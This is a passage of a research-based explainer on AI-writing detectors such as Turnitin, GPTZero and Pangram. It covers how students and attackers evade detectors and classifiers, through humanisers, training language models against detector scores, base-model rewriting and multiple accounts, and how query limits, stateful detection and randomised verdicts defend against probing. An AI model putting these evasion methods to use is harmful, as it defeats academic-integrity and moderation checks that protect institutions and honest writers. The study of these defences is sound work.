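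### What Turnitin shows, and to whom

Turnitin's model scores each sentence from 0 to 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and labels sentences above a threshold as AI. The document's score is the percentage of sentences labeled as AI. Instructors and administrators see this percentage and a report that highlights those sentences.

Turnitin hides low scores even from instructors. A result between 1% and 19% appears as an asterisk, with no number or highlights, because false positives are more common at low percentages, according to Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection*. In a 40-sentence essay, the instructor sees only the asterisk if the model labels seven sentences as AI (17.5%), but sees "20%" and the highlighted sentences if it labels eight.

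The company aims to flag fewer than 1% of documents written entirely by people. Before each update, it tests the detector on more than 700,000 academic papers that predate ChatGPT. To keep false flags rare, it accepts that the detector will miss some AI writing, so a document that scores 50% could be as much as 65% AI-written.

Students can't see Turnitin's AI score or report. According to the University of Houston's *Turnitin's New AI Detector Score*, this is true even when the instructor lets them see the similarity report, which measures how much of the text matches other sources. But instructors can download the AI report as a PDF and share it with a student.

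Turnitin Clarity, the company's online writing space, also limits how often students can submit. If the instructor allows resubmission, students can submit up to three times in 24 hours until the due date, according to Turnitin's guide for instructors. After the third attempt, the submit button stops working until a stated time. Before each submission, students get a warning that the instructor will see the latest text with its similarity and AI reports. Between attempts, a student may therefore have a similarity report but has no AI score.

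Each new submission deletes the previous one, along with the instructor's comments and any grade. An instructor who hasn't saved the earlier reports may therefore never learn that a student resubmitted a heavily flagged draft a few hours later and got a low AI score.

Students who can't see their score still get one slow and unreliable signal, which is whether anyone accuses them of using AI. If nobody does, the essay may have passed the detector, or the instructor may not have opened the report.

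Turnitin also refuses to name the rewriting tools it can detect, because a list "would make it easier for students to evade our system". It does publish a list of more than thirty language models whose writing it can detect, none released after March 2026. Students can use that list in a similar way, by checking which models are missing.

### When two public detectors disagree

GPTZero and Pangram are commercial detectors that sell scores to the public. A student could test an essay on either one before handing it in, but the result is useful only if the detector that hides its score usually gives similar scores.

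Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured how well these two agree. They took 642 abstracts of published papers and had the language model Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each. They then put all the texts through Undetectable AI, one of many tools sold as "humanisers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. The table gives the results for abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

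| | Before humanising | After humanising |
|---|---|---|
| AI versions that Pangram missed | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| AI versions that GPTZero missed | 38.4% | 96.1% |
| Correlation between the two detectors' rankings | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Agreement on verdicts beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.54 | 0.22 |

Before humanising, the detectors ranked the texts similarly, but GPTZero passed far more of the AI versions. Pangram must have flagged at least 65% of the versions GPTZero passed, even if every version Pangram missed also got past GPTZero. A student who tested an AI draft on GPTZero, saw it pass and handed it in to someone using Pangram would probably have been caught.

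After humanising, the two measures of agreement fell sharply, so one detector's answer became a poor guide to the other's ranking. But both detectors missed nearly all the AI versions, so at least 92% must have passed both. Kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, and two detectors that call almost every text human will mostly agree by chance. Low agreement therefore doesn't mean that a disguise that fools a visible detector will fail against a hidden one.

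Undetectable AI doesn't disclose its method, so the study can't show whether the company developed the tool using these detectors' output. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still meant the same thing.

### Training a text generator on a detector's score

Someone with access to a detector can use its score to train a language model. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had a model write two continuations of the same opening words, ran both through a detector, and treated the one scored as more human as the better answer. Training on thousands of these pairs made the model more likely to write text that the detector scored as human, while a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour.

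The synonym attacks on BERT needed new queries for each text, whereas a trained model needs none because it has already learned to write text that passes the detector.

The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher AI score than a random human text. An AUROC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They trained versions of Llama 2, a freely available language model, against different detectors, then tested each version on all five. Four of the detectors were commercial, and the fifth was a free OpenAI program based on the language model RoBERTa.

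| Detector used for testing | Before training | Trained against OpenAI's detector | Trained against Originality | Trained against Winston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Originality | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Winston | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Training a language model to evade OpenAI's free detector weakened Originality almost as much as training against Originality itself. Nicks and colleagues find this unsurprising, because Originality also used a model similar to RoBERTa. The same training didn't help against GPTZero or Sapling. Averaged over the four commercial detectors, AUROC fell by about 0.08, roughly half the figure in the paper's introduction.

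The Winston detector was easy to fool, but the model trained against it did little better than the original against most other detectors. The researchers conclude that training against a hard-to-fool detector usually transfers best to other detectors, because it relies on features that other accurate detectors also use. *Humanizing the Machine* (2024) reports that a model tuned against a weak detector does poorly against a strong one. A student who practises on a poor free detector may learn only that detector's quirks.

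About 10,000 queries were enough for the attack to make a clear difference, and that number typically cost less than $150 on the commercial detectors. GPT-4 slightly preferred the trained model's writing to the original's, while human judges slightly preferred the original's. When the researchers weakened the penalty too much, a model trained against GPTZero evaded detection almost completely but wrote nonsense about British battalions and "Zener Cards".

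In a test meant to resemble a classroom, Nicks and colleagues trained a small chat model to write stories that would get past the detector Originality. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human stories, Originality caught 89% of the model's stories before this training, 32% after one round and 23% after a second. The researchers advised people to stop relying on AI-text detectors.

### What carries over to a different detector

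These experiments used detectors and language models that are now several generations old. Later work found that text disguised to evade one detector could also evade a wider range of others, at least among research detectors.

Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, used OpenAI's RoBERTa detector to guide an ordinary language model's choice of words as it rewrote each text, without training any model. They tested the results on eight detectors, each set to flag 1% of human texts. The share of AI texts caught fell by an average of 88%, though one of the eight was the detector that had guided the rewriting. It fell by 99% for Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable the wording is to a language model, and by 64% for RADAR, whose makers had trained it to resist paraphrasing. Both of these detectors caught more of the texts after rewriting without guidance,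 so the guidance mattered.

Cheng and colleagues think text disguised from one detector also evades others because good detectors all learn roughly the same picture of human writing, which they need to avoid flagging what people write. Changing a text to fit one detector's picture therefore brings it closer to the others' as well.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a more limited effect in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained a rewriting model against the research detector MAGE and required the rewrites to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by an automatic comparison of the wording. The table shows how many AI texts each detector mistook for human writing.

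| Detector | Original AI text | Ordinary paraphrase | Rewrite trained against MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 1% | 3% | 73% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

The trained rewrites passed each detector more often than the original texts did, but much of the improvement on Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT came from paraphrasing alone. Training raised the pass rate above that of an ordinary paraphrase by 70 percentage points on MAGE, but by only 10 to 18 points on the four detectors not used in training.

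The researchers then trained a second model against RADAR and tested both models on the same texts. The second model got 95% of the texts past RADAR but only 19% past MAGE, while the model trained against MAGE got 86% past MAGE and 65% past RADAR. How well evasion transfers between two detectors can therefore depend on which one the model was trained against.

None of these training and rewriting experiments included Turnitin. The results suggest that hiding a detector makes it harder to beat but doesn't make it safe, and that hiding it helps most when it works differently from the public ones. Turnitin says it trains its model on its own large collection of academic writing, which might make the model somewhat different from public detectors. Wang, Shen and colleagues found something similar with a detector trained specifically on peer reviews of scientific papers. It kept more of its ability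 to tell AI reviews from human ones than general detectors did, though more AI reviews still got past it.

### Text that passes without any feedback

Hiding a detector's score from students can't stop evasion methods that don't use the score. Companies usually build a chatbot by training a base model to continue text of all kinds, then training it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that commercial detectors mostly recognise the effects of this further training.

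The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 were each given the first sentence of a human-written text, and detectors judged what they wrote next. GPTZero gave the base model's writing an average 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. This may also explain why GPTZero and Winston did little better than guessing on the untrained model in the 2024 experiments, which was also a base model.

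Xu and colleagues turned base models into rewriting tools without consulting any detector. Passing a text through such a tool repeatedly raised its human scores on both GPTZero and Pangram, but its meaning drifted further each time. After one pass, a news story about a police training exercise still got only an 8.2% probability of being human from GPTZero and 0% from Pangram.

According to *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026), Pangram acknowledges in its technical report that text from base models is outside its detector's scope. That scope is reasonable for a company whose customers mostly worry about chatbots, but hiding scores from students won't extend it to base-model text.

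Training a model on style can also help it evade detection without using a detector's answers. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), researchers trained Llama to change its writing style. At a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts, the detector MAGE caught 99% of the original model's texts but less than 20% of the retrained model's. Randomly chosen training examples reduced detection more than examples chosen by a classifier's scores.

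The same kind of training can make AI writing easier to catch. *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) describes rewarding a model for answers that are both good and easy to detect. This would help a school only if the companies behind students' chatbots adopted it, and students could still choose a different model.

### A fixed tool and an opponent who adapts

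Some tests are much more favourable to detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, including news stories, restaurant reviews and résumés. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It still caught AI passages after StealthGPT, a commercial humaniser, had rewritten them. GPTZero and Originality were more easily fooled.

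This is good evidence that Pangram could detect StealthGPT's output in 2025. It is weaker evidence that Pangram could catch someone who sees its results and keeps changing the text. A fixed tool's output has recognisable patterns, and a detector's makers can buy the tool and train on them. Turnitin says it has trained its detector on leading rewriting tools.

A detector is much weaker when students can see its verdicts, even though its measured accuracy is the same. Suppose it catches 97% of a humaniser's rewrites. A student who submits one rewrite without seeing a verdict has a 3% chance of getting through. If the student can check each rewrite and submit one that passes, the chance rises to about 9% with three rewrites and 78% with 50, assuming that each rewrite is an independent try. If the score is hidden, making 50 rewrites doesn't help, because the student can't tell which one to submit.

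A fixed tool can even make detection easier. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors on ChatGPT answers that a small language model had lightly rewritten. Every detector separated the rewritten answers from human ones at least as well as it had the originals, probably because the small model added patterns of its own. A second, heavier round of rewriting moved many texts towards the middle of the detectors' scales but did not make them look clearly human. Someone who tested only the light rewrites would have concluded that the detectors were robust.

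Humanisers also vary widely in how well they evade detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed a public comparison from October 2026 in which seven commercial detectors scored the output of eleven humanisers. The average probability that the text was human-written ranged from 13% for the least successful tool to 96% for the most successful, WriteHuman.

The tool at 13% was Undetectable AI. The same brand got more than 96% of abstracts past GPTZero and Pangram in Karr and colleagues' study, which appeared in August. The two studies used different texts, and the comparison included more detectors. The tool's settings or version may also have differed, or the detectors may have become better at detecting its output. A claim that a detector "resists humanisers", or that a humaniser "beats detectors", may not hold for long.

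A rewrite that passes a detector can also contain new errors. Each of the eleven tools altered or dropped at least one number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained one. Many of the quotations were only sample phrases or terms, but even when quotations are excluded, WriteHuman changed a number or name in 11 of 19 texts. A student who submits such an essay may get past the detector but lose marks for wrong dates.

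Wang, Zhu and Chen also tested Jev, a general model for choosing between options, by asking it whether a person or an AI had written each text. The texts were passages from US government agencies and versions rewritten by an openly available humaniser. With each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of the human originals, Jev caught 57% of the rewrites, while four research detectors caught between 5% and 20%. A student who tested an essay on any of those four could therefore be misled by a passing result. Jev's default threshold would be a poor basis for accusations because it flagged 24% of the human originals. The humaniser was another fixed tool, so the test doesn't show how well Jev would detect text from someone who had practised on it.

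Some companies that help teachers detect AI writing also help people produce or disguise it. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that Grammarly offers teachers a tool for checking authorship and offers writers a humaniser, while GPTZero can write a complete paper with citations. Jenny Maxwell, who runs education at Grammarly's parent company, summed up the race between detection and evasion as "Bigger cat, bigger mouse" and called it "ultimately, a dead end."

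### What an accused writer can see

A hidden score causes a different problem for someone who didn't cheat. Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that writers who say editors wrongly accused them of using AI are left wondering what triggered the result. Some fear losing work or their reputation before they can prove the detector wrong. A student in the same position needs to know at least the score and which sentences the detector flagged.

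If a university checks 50,000 honest essays a year, a detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 500 of them. Nicks and colleagues note that Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's detector in 2023 because of a rate of this size. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first decide what false positive rate they can tolerate, then set the detector's threshold to stay below it. In their tests, only Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5% and still detect AI text well.

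It is hard to know how many recent flags are mistakes. In Karr and colleagues' study, neither GPTZero nor Pangram flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when AI help was not an issue. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the originals from 2023 to 2025, and the rate was 27% in theology but only 2% in chemistry. The researchers emphasise that abstracts with long and academic words tend to score higher. But the older theology abstracts presumably had many such words too, and Pangram flagged none of them. Some of the recent abstracts probably did involve AI help, though the study can't show how many.

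People who use AI in ways their institution allows may face the greater risk. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to polish abstracts without giving it the rest of the paper. Pangram flagged 80% of the polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 49%. The researchers asked for more than grammar corrections, so these figures don't apply to a simple spelling check. Still, a student who polishes their own essay with a chatbot may be more likely to be accused than one who puts a fully AI-written essay through a good humaniser.

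Institutions that withhold the score can reply that it doesn't decide a misconduct case. In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, the University of Melbourne tells staff that a high score is not proof of misconduct and that a regular or formulaic style can raise the risk of a false positive. Turnitin says instructors shouldn't act on the percentage alone. If the case against a student rests on other evidence, the student can answer that evidence without seeing the score.

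That reply is weaker when the score prompted the search for other evidence. An instructor who has seen "85%" may read an awkward paragraph as a sign of guilt, and the student can't point out that the highlighted passage is a standard description of a laboratory method.

Even with full disclosure, a student could learn which sentences the model flagged but perhaps not why. Turnitin says its model combines many learned patterns, so the company can't always explain a result in terms of simple features.

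Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. An honest student can often provide these without knowing anything about the detector. But drafts are becoming less reliable evidence. Constantin describes "autotypers", which type a finished AI essay into a document over several hours, with fake typos and corrections, so that it looks like a real writing session. It is harder to fake a discussion of the essay this way, but a discussion takes more of the instructor's time.

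The case for hiding the score is strongest before a student submits the final version and much weaker after an accusation. A visible score during drafting would let students test one version after another. A report on a finished essay gives the accused student only one result, whereas Nicks and colleagues needed about 10,000 queries to make a model clearly harder to detect. Students could pool their reports, but these would cover only essays whose results instructors had chosen to share, not texts designed to test the detector. Showing the report to every accused student would therefore reveal little about the detector. Turnitin's PDF report already makes this possible, but the instructor who made the accusation decides whether to share it.

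## Limits on attempts and detection of repeated probing

One answer tells a prober very little, so an operator can keep showing feedback and limit how many answers each person gets. Suppose a service allows three attempts a day, as Turnitin does for resubmitted essays. The First-N attack on a naive Bayes spam filter needed about 3,000 queries to find its list of words, which would take 1,000 days on one account. On 100 accounts it would take 10 days:

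days needed = queries ÷ (attempts per day × accounts)

A cap of three attempts a day per account therefore works only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get. It is a real limit at a university that gives each student one account, but a much weaker one in a comment section that asks only for an email address. Smaller jobs also need fewer accounts. If disguising one text takes 50 queries, a prober could do it in 17 days with one account, or in one day with 17 accounts.

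A service can also limit the number of attempts per text, as OpenWeb does by giving users a single chance to edit a comment, but it then has to recognise when someone resubmits the same text as new.

### Counting rejections instead of attempts

Capping rejections instead of all attempts mostly avoids restricting honest users who post a lot, because they rarely have many posts rejected. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that rejections also hurt probers most, since a platform may respond by slowing down, suspending or banning the account.

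The researchers found that existing label-only attacks on an image classifier were not designed to avoid rejections, and between 50% and 84% of their queries were rejected. The attack that needed the fewest queries used 328, of which 244 were rejected. A version designed to avoid rejections had fewer than half as many, but made two to three times as many accepted queries. It would still receive about a hundred rejections, enough to lose ten accounts if the platform closes each one after ten rejections.

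The First-N attack would do badly under such a cap, because every unhelpful word it tests leads to another rejection.

Some probers can reduce rejections by making far more accepted queries. One of the redesigned attacks cut rejections by a third or slightly more, but needed at least 350 times as many accepted queries. Debenedetti and colleagues think this would make sense only if a rejection were about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an accepted query. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that such attacks can make millions of accepted queries for every hundred rejected ones. Even a generous limit on total attempts would help, since one account making 1,000 posts a day would need nearly three years to make a million queries.

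Rejections also attract attention. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), even a few hundred are plenty to alert defenders.

### Fifty attempts per text

In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) measured what a prober can achieve under a realistic limit on attempts. Social networks don't disclose how many posts they accept from one user, so the researchers used estimates of 10 to 100 a day and allowed 50 queries per text. They attacked classifiers trained to recognise propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) news.

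The TREPAT method uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text. A simple version submits the rephrasings whole. The full version splits them into small changes, such as replacing "rise of" with "surge in", and combines the changes that lower the classifier's score most. The table shows how often each version changed the verdict of a classifier based on BERT, compared with BERT-ATTACK, an older method that replaces single words.

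| What the classifier looks for | Average length | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| False claims | 41 words | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 0% | 19% | 30% |

The cap protected long texts better than short ones. BERT-ATTACK starts by removing each word in turn to measure how much it affects the classifier's output, so on a typical news article it used up its 50 queries before replacing anything. The cap would hinder the attack much less on a service that highlights influential words.

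Larger classifiers weren't consistently safer. Rephrasing the whole text succeeded against a seven-billion-parameter classifier based on Google's Gemma model for 75% of the propaganda texts and 55% of the claims.

TREPAT still outperformed the older methods at limits of 10 and 100 queries. A method designed for unlimited queries showed an advantage only at 250. A cap of 50 therefore mostly keeps out methods that TREPAT has already replaced.

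The query limit in these tests was more realistic than the feedback. TREPAT received the classifier's exact score after every query, whereas a social network would usually show only that it had rejected the post. But hiding the score might not protect short texts, since Guo and colleagues' label-only attack usually succeeded on short film reviews within the same limit, although it often changed their meaning.

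Some of TREPAT's successes probably have the same problem. Successful whole rephrasings of propaganda averaged only 0.54 on an automatic measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for the small changes. Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best rival method. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's as closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. That doesn't establish how many texts kept their meaning, because the better of two versions may still have changed it. For the statement that the mythical horse Sleipnir has eight legs, TREPAT produced "eight hooves!" and BERT-ATTACK produced "six legs".

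Capping the number of queries per text also does little against someone who applies what they learn from one text to another. Przybyła and colleagues describe an earlier system that trains on many texts against the same classifier and then needs far fewer queries for each new one. They note that this may not work if the operator updates the classifier often.

### Remembering earlier queries

Probing usually involves submitting many slightly different versions of one input. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed detecting this pattern by storing each account's past queries. Their defence compares each new image with the stored ones and bans the account if too many are too similar.

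*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) shows that banning accounts does little against an attacker with spare ones. In its example, an attack needed 328 queries, and the defence banned each account after about 50. The attacker switched accounts after each ban, and the classifier answered 322 of the queries. *Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) points out that such defences assume the operator can link queries to identifiable people who don't work together.

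Li and colleagues' defence, Blacklight, compares each query with all earlier ones, whichever account they came from. Fully comparing one image with a million others took 23 minutes on their server, so Blacklight stores a short fingerprint of each image and compares the fingerprints instead.

The principle is easier to see with words. The sentence "Members can bring a friend to Friday's free bonus class at noon" has twelve words and ten overlapping runs of three words, starting with "Members can bring" and "can bring a". Changing "bonus" to "extra" alters the three runs that contain "bonus" and leaves the other seven unchanged. Two unrelated sentences would probably share no runs.

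Blacklight rounds an image's pixel values so that tiny changes disappear, then takes runs of 20 or 50 values. It converts each run into a number using a one-way hash, a function that is impractical to reverse, and keeps 50 of these numbers as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier image, Blacklight rejects the new one. The calculation includes secret random values, which make it hard for an attacker to predict how a change will affect the fingerprint.

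Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with eight attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within two to eight queries and always within 42. When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, the most efficient attacks almost always succeeded on small photographs after little more than 1,000 queries. In a smaller test on film reviews, Blacklight also stopped three text attacks that otherwise worked 86% to 100% of the time.

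An operator can't store fingerprints forever, so Li and colleagues suggest clearing them every day or two. A patient attacker could stop after each rejection and resume once the fingerprints are cleared. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of the paper, calculated that the fastest attack would take 1,092 days this way if the operator cleared them daily. Using extra accounts wouldn't speed this up, because fingerprints from all accounts are stored together.

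A classifier's record of past queries cannot include queries that people make to other classifiers. If a student tests an essay on a public detector and submits only the final version to Turnitin, Turnitin has no earlier versions to compare it with.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested Blacklight and three similar defences against attackers who adapted to them. Adapting raised the success rate of the best attacks from almost zero to nearly 100%. All six adapted attacks got past Blacklight at least 81% of the time on a standard set of small photographs, and between 38% and 100% of the time on larger ones.

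Feng and colleagues explain that each refused query reveals something about the defences. Refusals are therefore another source of feedback, in this case about the program that detects probing.

The defences made attacks only slightly more expensive. At the prices that commercial image classifiers charged, the extra queries cost from less than $1 to about $18 per successful attack. To get around the defence that bans accounts, Feng and colleagues used multiple accounts. These attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts and succeeded at least 98% of the time.

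When the researchers made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, treat the trade-off between detecting more attacks and raising fewer false alarms as inherent in defences that remember queries. Designers usually choose the balance by trial and error.

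Nearly all these tests used images. The exception among the main ones was a malware detector, whose input the researchers arranged in a grid like an image. An attacker can change thousands of pixels imperceptibly, but a reader may notice a single changed word, so the results may not fully apply to text.

Feng and colleagues tried one text attack as a preliminary test. Blacklight reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, but adapting the attack raised it to 78%. The adapted version changed 20% of the words on average, enough to make many texts read strangely or mean something else. The test suggests that Blacklight's protection of text is also fragile, but a spammer who needs readable advertisements might succeed less often.

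Tsingenopoulos and colleagues similarly concluded, working with image classifiers, that attackers who adapt eventually get past a fixed defence of this kind. They therefore recommend defences that also adapt.

### Honest drafts also look alike

The smaller and more precise a correction is, the more it resembles probing. Suppose a spam filter blocks a gym receptionist's notice about Friday's class, and she changes "bonus" to "extra". Seven of the notice's ten three-word sequences stay the same, so a rule that rejects any text sharing more than half its sequences with an earlier one would block her correction, even if the spam filter would have accepted it.

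Li and colleagues measured how often Blacklight wrongly flagged naturally similar inputs. It flagged 0.37% of photographs found on Flickr with the same search word, 1.74% of video frames and 0.49% of film reviews. Different people write most film reviews independently, so that rate is weak evidence of how often Blacklight would flag successive drafts by one person. Video frames are a closer comparison, but they don't involve anyone deliberately revising a rejected image.

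Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms on a large platform. Li and colleagues mention that Twitter processed 340 million tweets a day, and a false alarm rate of 0.49% would flag about 1.7 million of them.

Honest revision is common on services that invite it, such as Twitter with its warnings and Reddit with its Post Guidance. If either service rejected a text because it resembled an earlier one, as Blacklight does with images, people couldn't act on the feedback.

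Email is a further complication because legitimate senders often send nearly identical messages on purpose. A club that writes to 500 members and greets each by name produces 500 near-duplicates, and a campaign produces them too when its supporters all send the same letter to a politician.

A service that handles text would therefore do better to count near-duplicates and act only when there are many. The receptionist might write three or four versions of her notice, whereas TREPAT used 25 to 50 queries per text on average and First-N used thousands. A limit of ten similar drafts would leave most honest writers unaffected and interrupt many of these attacks, though some attacks on short texts would still succeed within ten attempts. The service should count only rejected drafts, so that a club's newsletter doesn't trigger the limit.

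### Responding to a suspicious series

When a service notices a long series of similar drafts, the mildest response is to slow the person down. ADL's *Posting Content and Comments*, design advice from an anti-hate organisation, recommends limiting how many chances people get to fix a comment and adding a delay between them. It quotes Ido Goldberg, a product executive at OpenWeb, saying the company saw some people trying to trick its system, "but not as much as we thought".

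A prober can easily avoid a delay between submissions by using a second account. Delaying the verdict works better against searches in which each query depends on the previous answer. If every verdict takes an hour, 50 queries in sequence take about two days, however many accounts the prober has. But a prober who can test 3,000 words at once from different accounts still waits only an hour. Honest writers may also not want to wait an hour to post a comment.

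*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a delay that grows as a user learns more. Before reading each answer, the user's computer must solve a puzzle by trial and error. The service sets the puzzle's difficulty by estimating how much information the user's queries have revealed so far, and each step up doubles the expected work. Ordinary users needed at most about twice the usual computing time, while people trying to copy the model needed up to 100 times as much.

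This approach keeps the answers accurate, but the service tracks a separate total for each user, so it must recognise people who return under another name. The estimate also rises faster for inputs on which several versions of the model disagree, so an honest writer with a borderline text would probably face harder puzzles than someone whose text is clearly acceptable.

Suspension is harsher, so mistakes do more harm. ADL recommends it for people who repeatedly ignore warnings and try to trick the system. Li and colleagues decided against bans because an innocent user could lose their account to a false alarm, while a well-equipped attacker would switch to another. Suspension makes more sense where accounts are hard to replace, but losing such an account also does more harm to an honest user.

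Human review is the best way to tell honest redrafting from probing, because a moderator who compares the drafts can see whether the writer removed an insult or only respelled it. Moderators could not review 1.7 million flagged tweets a day this way, but they might be able to review only the people who have had ten similar drafts rejected.

A service could also reject any new draft that closely resembles one it has already rejected, without running the classifier again. The prober then learns nothing about the effect of the change, and can't easily tell whether the draft was rejected by the classifier or for its resemblance to the earlier one. This might remove some of the information that Feng and colleagues exploited, but they tested defences that openly refused queries or banned accounts, so how well it would work is unknown.

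When a message closely resembles an earlier one, the service should reuse the earlier verdict only if it was a rejection. If it also reused acceptances, a spammer could get a harmless message accepted and then insert an advertisement by changing a few words.

Repeating an earlier rejection may be worse for an honest writer than delaying the verdict. Someone who deletes the one offensive word in a comment is still rejected and may conclude that the word wasn't the problem. The service could avoid this by giving a few real verdicts before it starts repeating them, and by offering to send the latest draft to a moderator.

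## Random answers as a defence

A service can also make its answers less reliable by deliberately returning the wrong verdict some of the time. A prober who adds the word "meeting" to a message and sees "accepted" then can't be sure that the word helped. But as Lowd and Meek warned, the prober can average out the errors by sending more test messages.

### Sending the same message thirteen times

Suppose each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. A prober sends the same message 13 times and believes the majority, which is wrong only if at least seven of the verdicts are:

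Σ (*k* = 7 to 13) C(13, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(13 − *k*) ≈ 0.007

The prober now makes a mistake 0.7% of the time but has to send 13 times as many messages. The First-N attack on naive Bayes would need about 40,000 test messages instead of 3,083, which is still fewer than the 100,000 that Lowd and Meek thought reasonable for a campaign of 10 million. The prober can save messages by sending copies only until one verdict leads by four, which takes fewer than seven copies on average and gives the wrong result 0.4% of the time.

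Random answers hurt honest users more than probers, because most honest users send a message only once and a fifth of them get the wrong verdict. Lowering the error rate to 5% would help them, but a prober would then need only three copies of a message to get their own error rate below 1%.

Random verdicts also help a spammer who isn't trying to learn anything about the filter. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a filter catches a message with probability *p* each time, it catches all of *N* copies with probability *p*^*N*. If *p* is 80%, a spammer who sends ten identical copies has an 89% chance of getting at least one through.

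### Four ways to add randomness

How much a prober gains from repeating a query depends on where the randomness comes from.

| Design | What repeating one text achieves | What a prober can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on each answer | Averages out the noise | Nearly everything exact answers would show, for more queries |
| Noise fixed for each text | Nothing, because the answer never changes | The typical answer for many slightly different texts |
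| Noise only near the boundary | Averages out the noise | Which texts are close to the boundary |
| Random choice among classifiers | Shows roughly how often the service accepts the text | Which texts all the classifiers accept |

An attacker can average out fresh noise on a score, but halving the error takes four times as many queries. Suppose the four-word filter adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each total it displays. Sending "free bonus" and "free bonus meeting" 100 times each would usually put the weight of "meeting" within about 0.6 of its true value of −2. That takes 200 queries, compared with two if the filter showed exact totals, so a cap on attempts would make the attack much harder.

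A service can fix the noise for each text by calculating it from the text and a secret key. Submitting the same text again then gives the same answer, which also stops the spammer who simply resends a message. But the prober can still change words that the filter ignores. The four-word filter ignores "hello", "thanks" and "regards", so 13 versions of a message with different greetings would work almost as well as 13 copies did before. The service could ignore punctuation and spacing when it calculates the noise, but ignoring every harmless change of wording would be harder.

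Adding noise only near the boundary spares most honest users, since clearly acceptable messages always pass. However, Lowd and Meek warn that the noise may show the prober where the boundary is. If the four-word filter answers at random whenever the total is between 1 and 3, "free bonus" is always blocked, but "free bonus meeting" sometimes passes. The mixed verdicts reveal that the longer message is close to the threshold, where First-N needs to start. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes a related design in which the uncertain region is where two models trained on different features disagree.

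Choosing at random among several classifiers leaves no single boundary for a prober to find by averaging repeated answers. If a service picks one of two classifiers for each message, a text that only one of them accepts gets through about half the time. To get through reliably, the prober has to keep editing until the text passes both. This is harder than fooling one classifier, but how much harder depends on how different the two are.

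### Spam filters that use different features

In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012), Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer tested this idea on 2,000 emails, half of them spam. They condensed about 250,000 word features into 20 numerical ones, then trained one filter on all 20 and two smaller filters, each on a random ten. The defence switched between the two smaller filters at random.

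| Share of emails classified correctly | One filter | Two filters, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 98.4% | 96.2% |
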